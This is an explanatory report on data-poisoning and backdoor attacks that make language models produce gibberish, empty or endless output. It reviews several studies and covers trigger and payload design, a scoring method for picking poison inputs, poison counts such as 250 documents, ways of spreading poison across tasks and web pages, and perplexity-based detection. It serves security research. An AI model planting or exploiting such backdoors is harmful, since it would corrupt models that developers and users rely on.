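# Degenerate-output attacks on language models: how repetition and nonsense are induced, measured and detected

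## What degenerate-output attacks are

A degenerate-output attack makes a language model produce output that fails as language or as an answer, such as random characters, one repeated phrase or nothing at all. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built models that answered normally unless the input contained the name "James Bond". When the name appeared, the tampered model's answers averaged two characters, compared with 27 for an untampered model. When asked to title a passage that mentioned the name and described a naval battle, the tampered model answered "a".

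### How a model writes and stops

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model takes the prompt x and the tokens y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁ it has already produced, and computes a probability p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) for each possible next token yᵢ. The software around the model picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

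An answer ends the same way, when the software picks a special end-of-text token from the vocabulary. No separate mechanism checks whether the answer is complete. If the end-of-text token had the same probability q at every step, the average answer would last about 1/q steps, or 200 steps if q is 0.005 and 20,000 if q is 0.00005. In real models q varies from step to step, but the length of the answer still depends heavily on it. The answer is empty if q is close to 1 at the start, and if q stays near zero it runs until it reaches the output cap, the largest number of tokens that the system allows in one answer. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used a cap of 16,384 tokens, the most that OpenAI's GPT-4o then supported.

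### Where outsiders' text gets in

The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model to predict the next token across a large body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model can continue a text but is awkward to use. Instruction tuning trains it further on instructions paired with answers, so that it follows new instructions. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) contrasts the trillions of tokens used in pretraining with tuning sets of around 10,000 conversations.

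Almost anybody can write text that ends up in pretraining data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point to Wikipedia edits, Reddit posts and personal websites. They cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia by timing edits to appear in the periodic copies that developers download. Attackers can also get text into instruction-tuning data, because developers pool public datasets, some of which accept submissions from anyone, and companies collect prompts from users and answers from outside contractors.

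It is less certain how much access those later openings give attackers. Zhang, Rando and colleagues acknowledge that companies often check tuning data by hand. Wan and colleagues concede that OpenAI trained its InstructGPT model on only a small fraction of the queries users submitted, so any one attacker's example would probably not have been included. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, raise the possibility that some contractors could be attackers, but note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less. Pretraining data is easier for attackers to reach, and its size makes it much harder to check.

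### Triggers and payloads

A poison example is a training example that an attacker wrote or chose. It usually pairs a trigger, which is a word or phrase in the input, with a payload, which is the behaviour the attacker wants whenever the trigger appears. Security researchers call the combination a backdoor.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a worked example. A model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima. The attacker then takes a fraction of the training examples, puts a fixed phrase before the question and changes the answer to agree with the user. After training, the model answers Quito when the phrase comes first and Lima otherwise. The phrase is the trigger, and agreeing with the user is the payload. Finding the trigger by testing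 the model would require guessing the phrase.

Clean accuracy measures how often a poisoned model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. In the capital-cities example, it is the share of ordinary questions the model answers correctly, and a well-hidden backdoor leaves this share at its original level of about 0.88. Souly and colleagues add near-trigger accuracy, which measures how often the model behaves normally when the input contains a phrase that only resembles the trigger. High values on both help the attacker, because even a tester who tries a phrase similar to the trigger sees nothing odd.

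To isolate the effect of the poison, experimenters need a clean model for comparison, which is the same model trained in the same way but without the poison examples. They need it because inserting a trigger can lower a model's score even if the model wasn't poisoned. Wan and colleagues point out that even a clean model will score somewhat lower if an experimenter swaps a new name into an article and leaves the reference summary unchanged. Experimenters also use held-out tasks, which are absent from training, to see whether the payload generalises. For example, a model that learned to fail at answering questions may also fail at translation.

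### Failures that read as normal text

"Quito" is the wrong answer, but there is nothing broken about it as text. It is a targeted error, in which the attacker chooses what the model will get wrong and how. Other targeted errors include a planted false fact, a hostile comment labelled as friendly because it mentions James Bond, and compliance with a harmful request that the model would otherwise refuse. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, relays the account of a writer who published an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating technology journalists and found leading chatbots repeating it within a day. (A day is too short for a new round of pretraining, so the chatbots probably found the page through web search.)

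Souly and colleagues describe the difference in terms of the model's probabilities. Random text after a trigger is "a collapse in the generative distribution", whereas a payload such as switching from English to German moves the distribution in a chosen direction. The US standards agency NIST (2025) makes a roughly similar distinction when it sorts attacks by their aim. Degenerate output fits its category of availability breakdown, which means disrupting other people's access to a system's outputs or functions. Other categories include integrity violation, which makes the system produce output that serves the attacker, and misuse enablement, which gets round the owner's restrictions.

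Degenerate-output attacks fit the availability category imperfectly. NIST observes that availability poisoning is usually detectable because the model's scores on standard metrics drop. This is true of a model that fails on every input, but one that fails only after a trigger keeps its scores. In this respect it resembles the backdoors that NIST lists as integrity violations in its account of predictive models.

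Fluent refusals are harder to classify. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* describes poison examples that answer harmless instructions by politely declining and giving a plausible reason. Such a refusal is as useless to the user as gibberish, but the user may well attribute it to ordinary caution, and a filter that looks for broken text would miss it. This report therefore treats refusals as a related attack, not as degenerate output.

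Length alone doesn't make an output degenerate either. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "overthinking", where an answer is needlessly long but stays on the task and stops normally, from "unbounded drift", where generation loses the task, the ability to stop, or both. Only drift is degenerate in the sense used here. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lengthened answers by up to 31.5 times by pushing models into prolonged self-doubt, and the individual sentences in such answers can still be readable. *BenchOverflow* (2026) studies very long answers to ordinary plain-text prompts, with no tampering.

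### Four kinds of degenerate output

Random text is a run of tokens or characters that makes no sense. Souly and colleagues and Zhang, Rando and colleagues both used it as the payload when they poisoned pretraining data. A loop is output that keeps repeating the same span of text. A near-empty answer is either a stray character or nothing at all, because the model produces the end-of-text token immediately. The poisoned models of Wan and colleagues gave both stray characters and empty answers. A non-stopping answer continues until it reaches the output cap.

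These kinds can overlap, since random text and loops are defined by content and the other two by length. A model that repeats "Hello" up to the cap both loops and fails to stop. But a loop can end after thirty rounds, and a model that counts upwards from zero can reach the cap without repeating any span. Gao and colleagues note that energy use and response time grow roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. A near-empty answer therefore costs the provider almost nothing, while an endless one costs as much as the cap permits.

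Researchers tend to call all of this "denial of service", a term from network security for making a service unusable. Its meaning varies between papers: the pretraining studies use it for random text, while Gao and colleagues use it for output that does not end.

### Who attacks, and from where

A data contributor gets text into a training set that somebody else assembles, and has no control over what happens next. An attacker needs very little to do this, because "almost anyone can create this content", as the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* puts it. In the experiments behind that announcement, Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to give models of up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) a backdoor that makes them produce random text.

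A fine-tuning customer uploads a dataset to a company's training service and can then use a modified copy of the company's model. The customer chooses the examples but cannot see the model's parameters or change the training procedure. Gao and colleagues use the term "data contributor" for this attacker too. They imagine the customer releasing the copy through a public store and then sending it requests that trigger endless answers.

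A model publisher has far more power because it controls the data, the training procedure and the parameters. Anyone who downloads and installs the finished model also gets the backdoor.

An ordinary user controls only the prompt. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) covers attacks made through the prompt alone, in which a crafted opening delays or prevents the end-of-text token. Miao and colleagues distinguish attackers who have a copy of the model, and can calculate which changes to a prompt will lengthen the answer, from attackers who can only send queries and read the responses. Someone other than the user can also carry out the attack, by putting harmful text in a document or code repository that the user's system reads, or by adding it to the request as an untrustworthy intermediary. The user then pays for the extra tokens.

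Sabotage is one motive for degenerate-output attacks, but some would-be saboteurs plant fluent errors instead, evidently because these are harder to spot. In January 2026 Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project that supplies website owners with corrupted data to hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect. Its stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and according to an insider, its material is code with logic errors. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) described groups that plant false claims online for chatbots to pick up, using stories that sound like a person talking. These groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report, falsely, that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

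Endless output is better suited to attackers who want to raise a provider's costs. A malicious user or a business rival can load the provider's servers, so that the provider pays for the computing and other customers wait. Legitimate traffic can also overload a service. Zhang, Wang and colleagues note that demand after the launch of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 saturated its computing capacity and disrupted the service. Delay can also be dangerous when a robot or vehicle depends on the model's answer.

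Some attackers may only want to keep models from using their web pages. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that a site owner could place a trigger on a page, so that a chatbot that fetches the page to answer a question produces gibberish. The model must already have learned the trigger, so somebody must first poison its training data. TechSpot's *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish* (2026) describes a simpler method, a font that gives scrapers gibberish in place of the page's text without using a trigger.

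### Exact match, ROUGE-L and perplexity

Exact match suits tasks with one short correct answer. Each answer scores 1 if it is identical to the reference answer and 0 if it is not, and the result is the percentage of ones:

exact match = 100 × (number of answers identical to their reference) / (number of answers)

For summaries and other free text, experimenters more often use ROUGE-L. It finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, allowing gaps. If L is the length of that sequence, m the length of the reference and n the length of the answer, then L/m is the recall, L/n is the precision, and the usual score combines the two:

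ROUGE-L = 100 × 2L / (m + n)

Suppose the reference is "the ministers signed the agreement in Paris" and the answer is "ministers signed a deal in Paris". The shared sequence is "ministers signed in Paris", so L = 4, m = 7, n = 6, and the score is 800/13, or about 61.5. Some studies report only the recall, which here is about 57. A stray letter scores zero on every version, but a fluent answer about the wrong thing can too, so neither exact match nor ROUGE-L can establish that an output is degenerate.

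Perplexity needs no reference answer. It measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, often a separate judge model. For a text of N tokens t₁, …, t_N:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

Perplexity is therefore the exponential of the negative mean of the tokens' log probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their natural logarithms are about −0.69, −1.39 and −2.08, the mean is −1.39, and the perplexity is exp(1.39), or 4. The judge model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If a nonsensical token with a probability of one in a million replaces the last one, the perplexity rises to 200. Scores for very short answers are erratic because a single odd token can change them this much, whereas it would have little effect in a long text.

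The cutoff for degenerate output is a matter of choice. Zhang, Rando and colleagues count a response as gibberish if its perplexity under Llama-3-8B-Instruct exceeds 100, which corresponds to a typical token probability below 1%. Souly and colleagues instead measure how much perplexity increases when they add the trigger, and count the attack as successful if the increase exceeds 50, so the two thresholds are not interchangeable.

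High perplexity is good evidence that text is random, but low perplexity is much weaker evidence that an output is normal. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, the planted refusals had a perplexity of 3.68, slightly below the 3.90 of the clean answers they replaced. A loop can also score low, because each repetition makes the next one easier to predict.

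## Poisoned instruction data that breaks tasks it never touched

Wan and colleagues built the "James Bond" models in an attempt to make one phrase ruin every task. They put poison examples into some of the tasks in an instruction-tuning set, then tested the trained model on tasks outside the set. An attack that carries over to new tasks is useful to someone who only contributes data, because they can't foresee what later users will ask the model to do. Earlier researchers had mostly poisoned language models to attack a single task.

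The training data came from *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), a public collection of 1,616 tasks, each with a written definition and worked examples. Its 88 contributors submitted tasks through the code-sharing site GitHub, where one or two other experts reviewed each submission, mainly to check that the instructions were clear. The average task has about 3,100 inputs with answers, so reviewers could plausibly have missed a few bad answers.

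Wan and colleagues used this collection to tune T5, an older Google model, in sizes from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. They trained on 756 tasks and held out 119 from categories that the training tasks did not cover, so a model tested on writing titles had never trained on a title-writing task. They assumed an attacker who could add roughly 50 to 500 examples and could not see the model's parameters.

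### How the attack chooses its inputs

The method for choosing inputs comes from a simpler attack in the same paper. In this sentiment attack, the trigger makes a model classify any text containing it as positive, so that the model labels a hostile comment as friendly or a threat as harmless. An attacker can teach the model this association by submitting texts that mention the trigger with the label "positive". To find out which texts would teach it fastest, Wan and colleagues began with a thought experiment about a much simpler model.

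Imagine a linear classifier that ignores word order and only counts words and short phrases. If xᵢ is the number of times phrase i occurs in the text and wᵢ is the weight the classifier has learned for it, then

p(positive | x) = σ(z), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

One of these phrases is the trigger, with count x_T and weight w_T. The attacker wants w_T to grow so large that the trigger outweighs everything else in the text. When the classifier trains on an example labelled positive, its loss is L = −log σ(z). The slope of this loss with respect to z is −1/(1 + e^z), and z rises by x_T for each unit of w_T, so

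∂L/∂w_T = −x_T / (1 + e^z)

Training moves each weight against its gradient, so one poison example raises w_T by an amount proportional to x_T/(1 + e^z). This amount is large when the trigger occurs many times and z is very negative, which means the classifier was confident the text was negative. If a text mentions the trigger once and has z = 2, the classifier already gives it an 88% chance of being positive, and x_T/(1 + e^z) is 0.12. For a text that mentions the trigger three times and has z = −2, the value is 2.64, which is 22 times as large.

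Wan and colleagues did not train a linear classifier. They kept its two criteria and estimated the second with a proxy model, an instruction-tuned model that the attacker trains separately. Each candidate text x receives the score

φ(x) = Norm(count(x)) − Norm(p(positive | x))

where count(x) is the number of times the trigger occurs and p is the proxy model's prediction. Norm rescales each quantity to run from 0 for the lowest value among the candidates to 1 for the highest. The paper illustrates the score with four sentences that have trigger counts of 1, 3, 1 and 2 and predicted probabilities of 0.62, 0.22, 0.92 and 0.53. If these were the only candidates, their scores would be about −0.57, 1, −1 and 0.06. The attacker would take the second sentence first.

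To get enough candidates, Wan and colleagues took existing datasets and used software to replace people's names with the trigger. The whole procedure needs only the proxy model's outputs, whereas the best earlier methods required higher-order gradients, which would have taken too much computation for models of this size.

It is less clear how the score applies to arbitrary tasks than to sentiment. Wan and colleagues say they used the same approximation, but a summary or a rewritten question has no positive label, and they don't define what replaces p(positive | x). The trigger count does still apply. In the poison example they print, the phrase occurs twice, once where it makes no grammatical sense.

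They compared scored inputs with randomly chosen ones only for the sentiment attack, so it is unknown how much the scoring contributed to the degenerate outputs. In the sentiment attack, random inputs made the model misclassify 83.8% of test examples on held-out sentiment tasks, compared with 69.2% for scored inputs. On held-out toxicity tasks, the model misclassified 37.7% with random inputs and 70.7% with scored inputs.

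### A random word or the trigger phrase

Wan and colleagues tried two kinds of poisoned answers for arbitrary tasks. One was a word drawn at random from the model's vocabulary for each poison example. The other was the trigger phrase itself, so the answer to a question about how often a society awards a prize was "James Bond". Anyone reading these examples would see that the answers were wrong. The paper includes a stealthier version in which every poison example has a correct label, but only for sentiment.

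Inserting the trigger into test inputs lowered scores by an average of 39.3 points when the payload was the repeated trigger and 20.0 points when it was random words. Inserting the same name lowered a clean model's score by 8.1 points, so the poison accounts for roughly 31 points of the first drop and 12 of the second. On inputs without the trigger, the poisoned model scored 47.4 and the clean model 46.24, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the poisoning.

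The drop was largest for question rewriting, at almost 70 points of ROUGE-L, but the attack doesn't necessarily work best on that task. Normal scores on question rewriting are high, so they can drop further. *Super-NaturalInstructions* notes that even copying the input scores well, because the reference answer shares so many words with it.

Wan and colleagues do not explain why the random words did less damage, but a likely reason is that they give the model nothing consistent to learn. If every word in a vocabulary of 32,000 is equally likely to be the answer, the model can do no better than give each a probability of about 0.00003. The experimenters used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, so a model that had only partly learned this flat distribution could easily still produce the correct answer. By contrast, when the answer is always the trigger phrase, every poison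 example raises the probability of the same tokens.

Later work with a fixed but meaningless payload offers some support for this explanation. In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's LLaMA2 7B to produce particular strings of random-looking characters. The attack succeeded 95.4% of the time with one string and 93.8% with another, so a model can evidently learn to write nonsense reliably if it is the same nonsense each time.

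### Why the answers were so short

A model that had learned the second payload perfectly would have answered "James Bond" whenever the name appeared. That phrase is ten characters long, but the model's answers averaged only 2.0 characters, so at most a fifth of them can have been as long as the phrase. The reference answers averaged 28.3 characters. The standard deviation of 12.7 characters for the model's answers suggests that a few were much longer than the average. Wan and colleagues found that the model often returned a single character or stopped at once. When they asked it to summarize a passage about a signed agreement, it produced only the end-of-text token.

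The paper calls this behaviour surprising and gives no mechanism. The poison examples may have taught the model to give short answers. Each example ends after a few tokens, so training raises the probability of the end-of-text token near the start of an answer when the trigger is present. On an unfamiliar task, the model might still stop early, but without first giving an answer.

Brevity can't be the whole explanation, though. The random-word payload was just as short but did much less damage. Brevity also doesn't explain the stray letters, which were not the answers in the poison examples. The model may have half-learned several answers and given them similar probabilities at the first position, so that an odd token came out slightly ahead. The probabilities at that position would show whether this happened, but Wan and colleagues do not report them.

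Models in *Layer of Truth* (2025) also produced broken text that nobody had planted. Their continued pretraining used coherent false statements, but after long training their output decayed into repetition and incoherence. One model still gave Marseille as the capital of France, but then asked for advice about neighbourhoods to stay in, as if posting on a travel forum. The proposed explanation is that the poison overwrote the model's ability to follow instructions. That can't explain the T5 results, because those models followed instructions as well as ever when the trigger was absent.

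Because of this mismatch, the failures may not resemble the poisoned training data. A search for answers that repeat the trigger phrase would have missed most of them, even though the phrase was the answer in every poison example.

### More tasks matter more than more examples

Wan and colleagues varied the number of poisoned tasks, the number of examples in each and the size of the model. The table gives the average loss when they inserted the trigger.

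| What they varied | Setting | Average drop, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | Clean model | 8.1 |
| Tasks poisoned, with 756 poison examples in total | 2 tasks | 10.6 |
| Tasks poisoned, with 756 poison examples in total | 36 tasks | 42.9 to 46.0, depending on the run |
| Poison examples per task | 5 | 38.8 |
| Model size | 770 million parameters | 36.9 |
| Model size | 11 billion parameters | 25.0 |

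The number of poisoned tasks made the largest difference. Wan and colleagues divided 756 poison examples among 2, 9, 18, 36 or 72 tasks. When they poisoned two tasks with 378 wrong answers each, the trigger did hardly more harm on held-out tasks than it did to a clean model. The trigger caused failures across the held-out tasks once the examples were spread over 36 tasks, with 21 wrong answers in each. At 18 tasks, the outcome still varied widely between training runs.

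The number of poison examples per task mattered much less, and five did almost as much damage as larger numbers. An attacker with a limited supply would therefore do better to spread them across many tasks. That is harder for a single contributor, who would need access to all of those tasks. But in a collection assembled from many small submissions, a few bad answers in each of several dozen tasks may attract less attention than hundreds in one.

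The minimum total number of examples is less clear. Wan and colleagues write in their abstract that "as few as 100 poison examples" can either change a phrase's sentiment or induce degenerate outputs. The sentiment experiments clearly support that number. For degenerate outputs, the task-diversity experiment used 756 examples, above the range of 50 to 500 that the paper assumes for an attacker. The paper doesn't state how many tasks were poisoned in the experiment that used five examples per task. If it was 36, the total would be 180.

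Later papers have dropped these details. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes the result from Wan and colleagues as about 100 examples making a model fail consistently on any input containing "Joe Biden". Wan and colleagues use Biden's name to illustrate the threat, but the experimental inputs they print contain "James Bond".

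### Model size and the number of held-out tasks

The paper is often cited for the finding that larger models are easier to poison. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) repeats it as a finding about instruction tuning in general. Wan and colleagues' abstract is easy to read this way because it describes larger models as "increasingly vulnerable to poisoning" without limiting the claim to one attack.

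The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable comes from the sentiment attack. With 100 poison examples, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified more than twice the share of test texts that the 770-million-parameter model did. The 11-billion-parameter model was about as vulnerable as the 3-billion one, which already misclassified nearly all the texts. In the degenerate-output attack, however, the smallest model lost 36.9 points and the largest lost 25.0, and Wan and colleagues themselves describe the largest as more robust.

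That isn't strong evidence that size protects a model against degenerate-output attacks either. The comparison covers only three sizes, and results could vary as much between training runs as between models. Wan and colleagues also don't report how much a clean model of each size lost.

Studies of other attacks have not consistently found that larger models are easier to poison. Xu and colleagues tested five FLAN-T5 models (instruction-tuned versions of T5) and found that the two largest were typically easier to poison than the other three. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, found no consistent relationship between size and vulnerability across 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Both studies used fluent payloads in these comparisons, so neither establishes how model size affects attacks that cause degenerate output.

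Wan and colleagues make a smaller error in their published abstract, where they claim degenerate outputs across "hundreds of held-out tasks". Their experimental setup lists 119. *Super-NaturalInstructions* has another 35 evaluation tasks for work across languages, but including them would bring the total to only 154. The preprint's abstract has "many" instead of "hundreds", though the larger claim remains in its results section. The experiment supports a large average drop over 119 tasks, with substantial losses across different kinds of task, but it doesn't establish that the model failed on every input.

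### Why the failure spreads

The experiments show that the failure reached categories of task absent from training, and that this depended on how many tasks contained poison, but they don't show what the model learned. The most natural explanation is that when only two tasks contain poison, the model can learn a narrow rule that the trigger matters only when the instruction resembles one of those two. When 36 tasks contain poison, the trigger is the main thing the poisoned examples have in common, so the simplest rule that fits them is one that ignores the task.

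The linear classifier from the thought experiment could not have learned the narrow rule, because its single weight for the trigger applies to every input, whatever the task. If T5 had behaved like the classifier, 756 examples in two tasks should have spread about as well as 756 in 36. Wan and colleagues conclude from the success of their scoring method that linear models can approximate language models. That may be true for choosing poison inputs, but their experiment on task diversity suggests that the approximation fails to predict how far the poison will spread.

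Ordinary instruction-following spreads to new tasks in a similar way. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, performance on unseen tasks improved by roughly the same amount each time the number of training tasks doubled, but more examples per task stopped helping beyond about 64. Poisoning likewise became more effective with more tasks and gained little from more examples. Wan and colleagues argue that the attack exploits the same ability to generalise that makes instruction-tuned models useful.

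The parallel is suggestive, but nobody has tested it directly, and the results by model size are evidence against it. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, larger models were consistently better at unseen tasks. If poison spread the same way, the trigger should have harmed the 11-billion-parameter model most, but it harmed that model least.

Some indirect evidence comes from the internals of models with a different backdoor, in which a trigger switches the output to another language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports that information about the trigger forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model's layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies an 8-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. About ten attention heads, which move information between positions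 in a text, combine the parts of the trigger into one signal at the last position of the input.

A signal that forms early and reaches the point where the answer begins could plausibly affect the output on any task. But the developers of the 8-billion-parameter model planted the phrase during pretraining, and it makes the model write fluent French. Nobody has done a comparable analysis of the T5 models.

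Results from other backdoors suggest that the type of trigger also matters. Xu and colleagues replaced only the instruction in their poison examples, leaving the inputs and labels unchanged. Models poisoned on a single dataset then gave the planted label on 15 unseen datasets. For example, a model that had learned to answer "Yes" to a question about a film review could also answer "Yes" when asked whether one sentence follows from another.

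The choice of trigger may explain why this attack spreads from one dataset while two-task poisoning failed in the T5 experiment. The trigger here is the instruction itself, which normally tells a model which task it is doing, so a narrow rule tied to the instruction would transfer along with it. In the T5 experiment, the trigger was the name "James Bond", which stayed the same while the instruction changed from task to task.

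An attack can also spread partially between similar tasks. *ShadowCoT* (2025) describes a backdoor that corrupts the reasoning of Mistral-7B, an open model. Trained on one set of algebra problems, the attack succeeded on 33.1% of problems from a different mathematics dataset. Those two tasks are far more alike than question answering and summarisation.

### Whether it would work on current models

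No published study appears to have repeated the arbitrary-task attack on a current instruction-tuned model. T5 was already several years old in 2023, and unlike most chatbots, it uses one part of the model to read the input and another to write the answer. The tasks in *Super-NaturalInstructions* also tend to have short answers. It is not known whether a model that normally writes several paragraphs would also collapse to a single letter.

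*PoisonForge* is the closest later test and uses the same collection of tasks. Sun and colleagues added ten poison examples from one writing task to 1,000 normal examples from 20 other tasks. The poison examples contained no trigger, and the payload was a planted word, such as a country's name in a poem. In their most vulnerable settings, 11 of the 12 models used the planted content in more than 70% of answers on the target task. On 50 held-out tasks, it appeared in 0.47% of answers on average, and in at most 6.6% for any model in any configuration.

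This finding agrees with the two-task result from 2023. In both cases, poisoning very few tasks mostly left other tasks unaffected. Sun and colleagues did not test a trigger placed in dozens of tasks, so their result is weak evidence about that case.

Other studies reproduce parts of the attack. Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Generative Models Degenerate*, poisoned models for text-generation tasks but did not test whether the damage reached held-out tasks. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo on data poisoned to make them comply with harmful requests or switch language. Success depended mainly on the absolute number of poison examples, and much less on their share of the dataset. If this also holds for degenerate output, adding clean data to the tuning set would do little to weaken the attack.

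The best reason to expect some resistance comes from Xu and colleagues, who poisoned two versions of LLaMA2 70B: the plain pretrained model and the chat version, which had been further trained on human preferences. On a film-review task, the attack succeeded 96.5% of the time against the plain model and 76.3% against the chat model. On a hate-speech task, the rates were 83.3% and 45.6%. Adding a few correctly answered examples to the prompt reduced the chat model's rates further, to 42.2% on film reviews and 28.5% on hate speech.

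Correct examples in the prompt did not protect the T5 models from the trigger in the 2023 experiments, where every training and test prompt contained two such examples. The difference may be that those models saw the poison and the correct examples together throughout training, and so learned to ignore the examples when the trigger appeared.

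## Random text planted in pretraining that survives instruction tuning

Wan and colleagues assumed an attacker who could add examples to the instruction-tuning set. An attacker who can only publish web pages has to plant the behaviour earlier, in pretraining, and it has to survive everything the developer does to the model afterwards, including instruction tuning on data that may be entirely clean.

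### From a web page to a training set

Most text on the web never reaches a model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the odds for text posted in public comment sections. They worked with pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and simulated the comments so as not to disturb live sites. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters of Dolma 3, an open training dataset. The chance that a comment aimed at a random page ends up in the training data is therefore

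0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to land 250 documents.

The figure is probably too high for random text, because the simulated comments were fluent questions and answers. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this rewriting on several kinds of poison, random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, compared with 65.3% for fluent claims that one brand was better than another.

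### Gibberish after clean tuning

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues tested how much of a backdoor remains after a model becomes a chatbot. They put poison documents directly into the training data instead of planting them on the web. They trained OLMo, an open model, in five sizes from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiments, 0.1% of those tokens came from the attacker and appeared at random points in training.

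Each poison document looked like a chat transcript. The user's message contained the trigger, and the assistant replied with 256 bytes of random Unicode characters, different every time. Chatbots use formatting to separate the user's turns from the model's, and an outsider may not know which format a developer will choose. The researchers therefore copied the formats of five other models and left out the one they would use themselves.

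They then tuned the models on clean data in two stages. The first was supervised tuning on helpful conversations and safe replies to risky requests. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. When the tuned models received ordinary instructions followed by the trigger, up to 100% of their answers were gibberish. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced gibberish no more often than clean ones.

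A poisoning rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1% at every model size. At 0.001%, which is one token in 100,000, or a million tokens in all, the effect was still clear after instruction tuning. The lowest rate tested, 0.0001% (100,000 tokens), no longer had a clear effect.

Random characters worked well here, although random words had been the weaker payload in the T5 experiments. One likely reason is that the T5 experiments used greedy decoding, which could still arrive at a correct answer, whereas sampling from a nearly flat distribution will usually pick something senseless. The random answers here were also much longer than one word. A model that trains on long stretches of nonsense learns to continue nonsense, so the trigger may only need to make the first few tokens nonsense.

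The models were trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of OLMo's full training data, so they were weaker than fully trained ones. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained version. A longer training run might change how well the backdoor lasts.

### Why the jailbreak did not last

Zhang and colleagues also tried a jailbreak payload, in which the trigger is meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. They poisoned the same share of the data (0.1%) and used the same tuning, but afterwards the poisoned models were not consistently less safe than clean ones.

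The trigger often made the models incoherent, though, and one of them answered a request for a xenophobic speech with a series of nearly identical, meaningless titles. Tuning had evidently left the models responsive to the trigger but unable to respond as the attacker wanted, so the intended jailbreak accidentally became a degenerate-output attack.

This suggests that a gibberish attack may outlast a jailbreak partly because its success test is easier to pass. A jailbreak succeeds only if the answer is both harmful and coherent, which Zhang and colleagues suspect was too much for models with so little training, while almost any breakdown in the text counts as a successful gibberish attack.

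Safety tuning also trains the model directly against the jailbreak, because its data includes many harmful requests with safe replies, but it discourages gibberish only indirectly, because all its example answers are coherent.

A third possible reason lies in pretraining itself. Souly and colleagues point out that a pretrained model will normally continue a harmful request with harmful text anyway. The trigger then adds little to the model's ability to predict the poison documents, so the model has little reason to learn it. Suppose the trigger raises the probability of a harmful continuation from 0.5 to 0.6. The training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability, falls by only 0.18. If the payload is random text, learning the trigger might raise the probability of the first token from one in a billion to one in 50,000, which lowers the loss by 9.9. Training would push the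 model far harder to learn the second association. (These probabilities are invented for illustration.)

Two fluent payloads also survived the tuning, so a payload's simplicity can't be the only reason it survives. One made the model repeat its prompt after the trigger, which could expose private instructions. The other had no trigger and made the model favor particular products or assert particular falsehoods.

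Later work suggests that the wording of the poison also matters. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a payload that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They too poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens and tuned the models on clean data, ending with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. They ran each model 32 times on every prompt and counted a success if any attempt produced the command.

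Poison written as chats, with a rare string of characters as the trigger, succeeded on no more than 1% of prompts after any stage. This design is close to the one that had produced gibberish almost every time. Poison that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if documenting how a system works, succeeded on 10.5% of prompts in the largest model, and on 92.7% when the trigger was a common kind of file path. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a response pattern more easily than something the model has learned as a fact. They did not test random text, so it is unknown whether prose would make that payload last longer too.

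### 250 documents at every size

The experiments with OLMo could not show whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the pretraining data or a fixed number of documents. Every model trained on the same amount of data, so a lower poisoning rate always meant fewer poisoned documents. If the attacker needs a fixed share, attacks on large models look impractical. At a rate of 0.001%, an attacker would need a million poison tokens for a model trained on 100 billion tokens, but 100 million for one trained on ten trillion.

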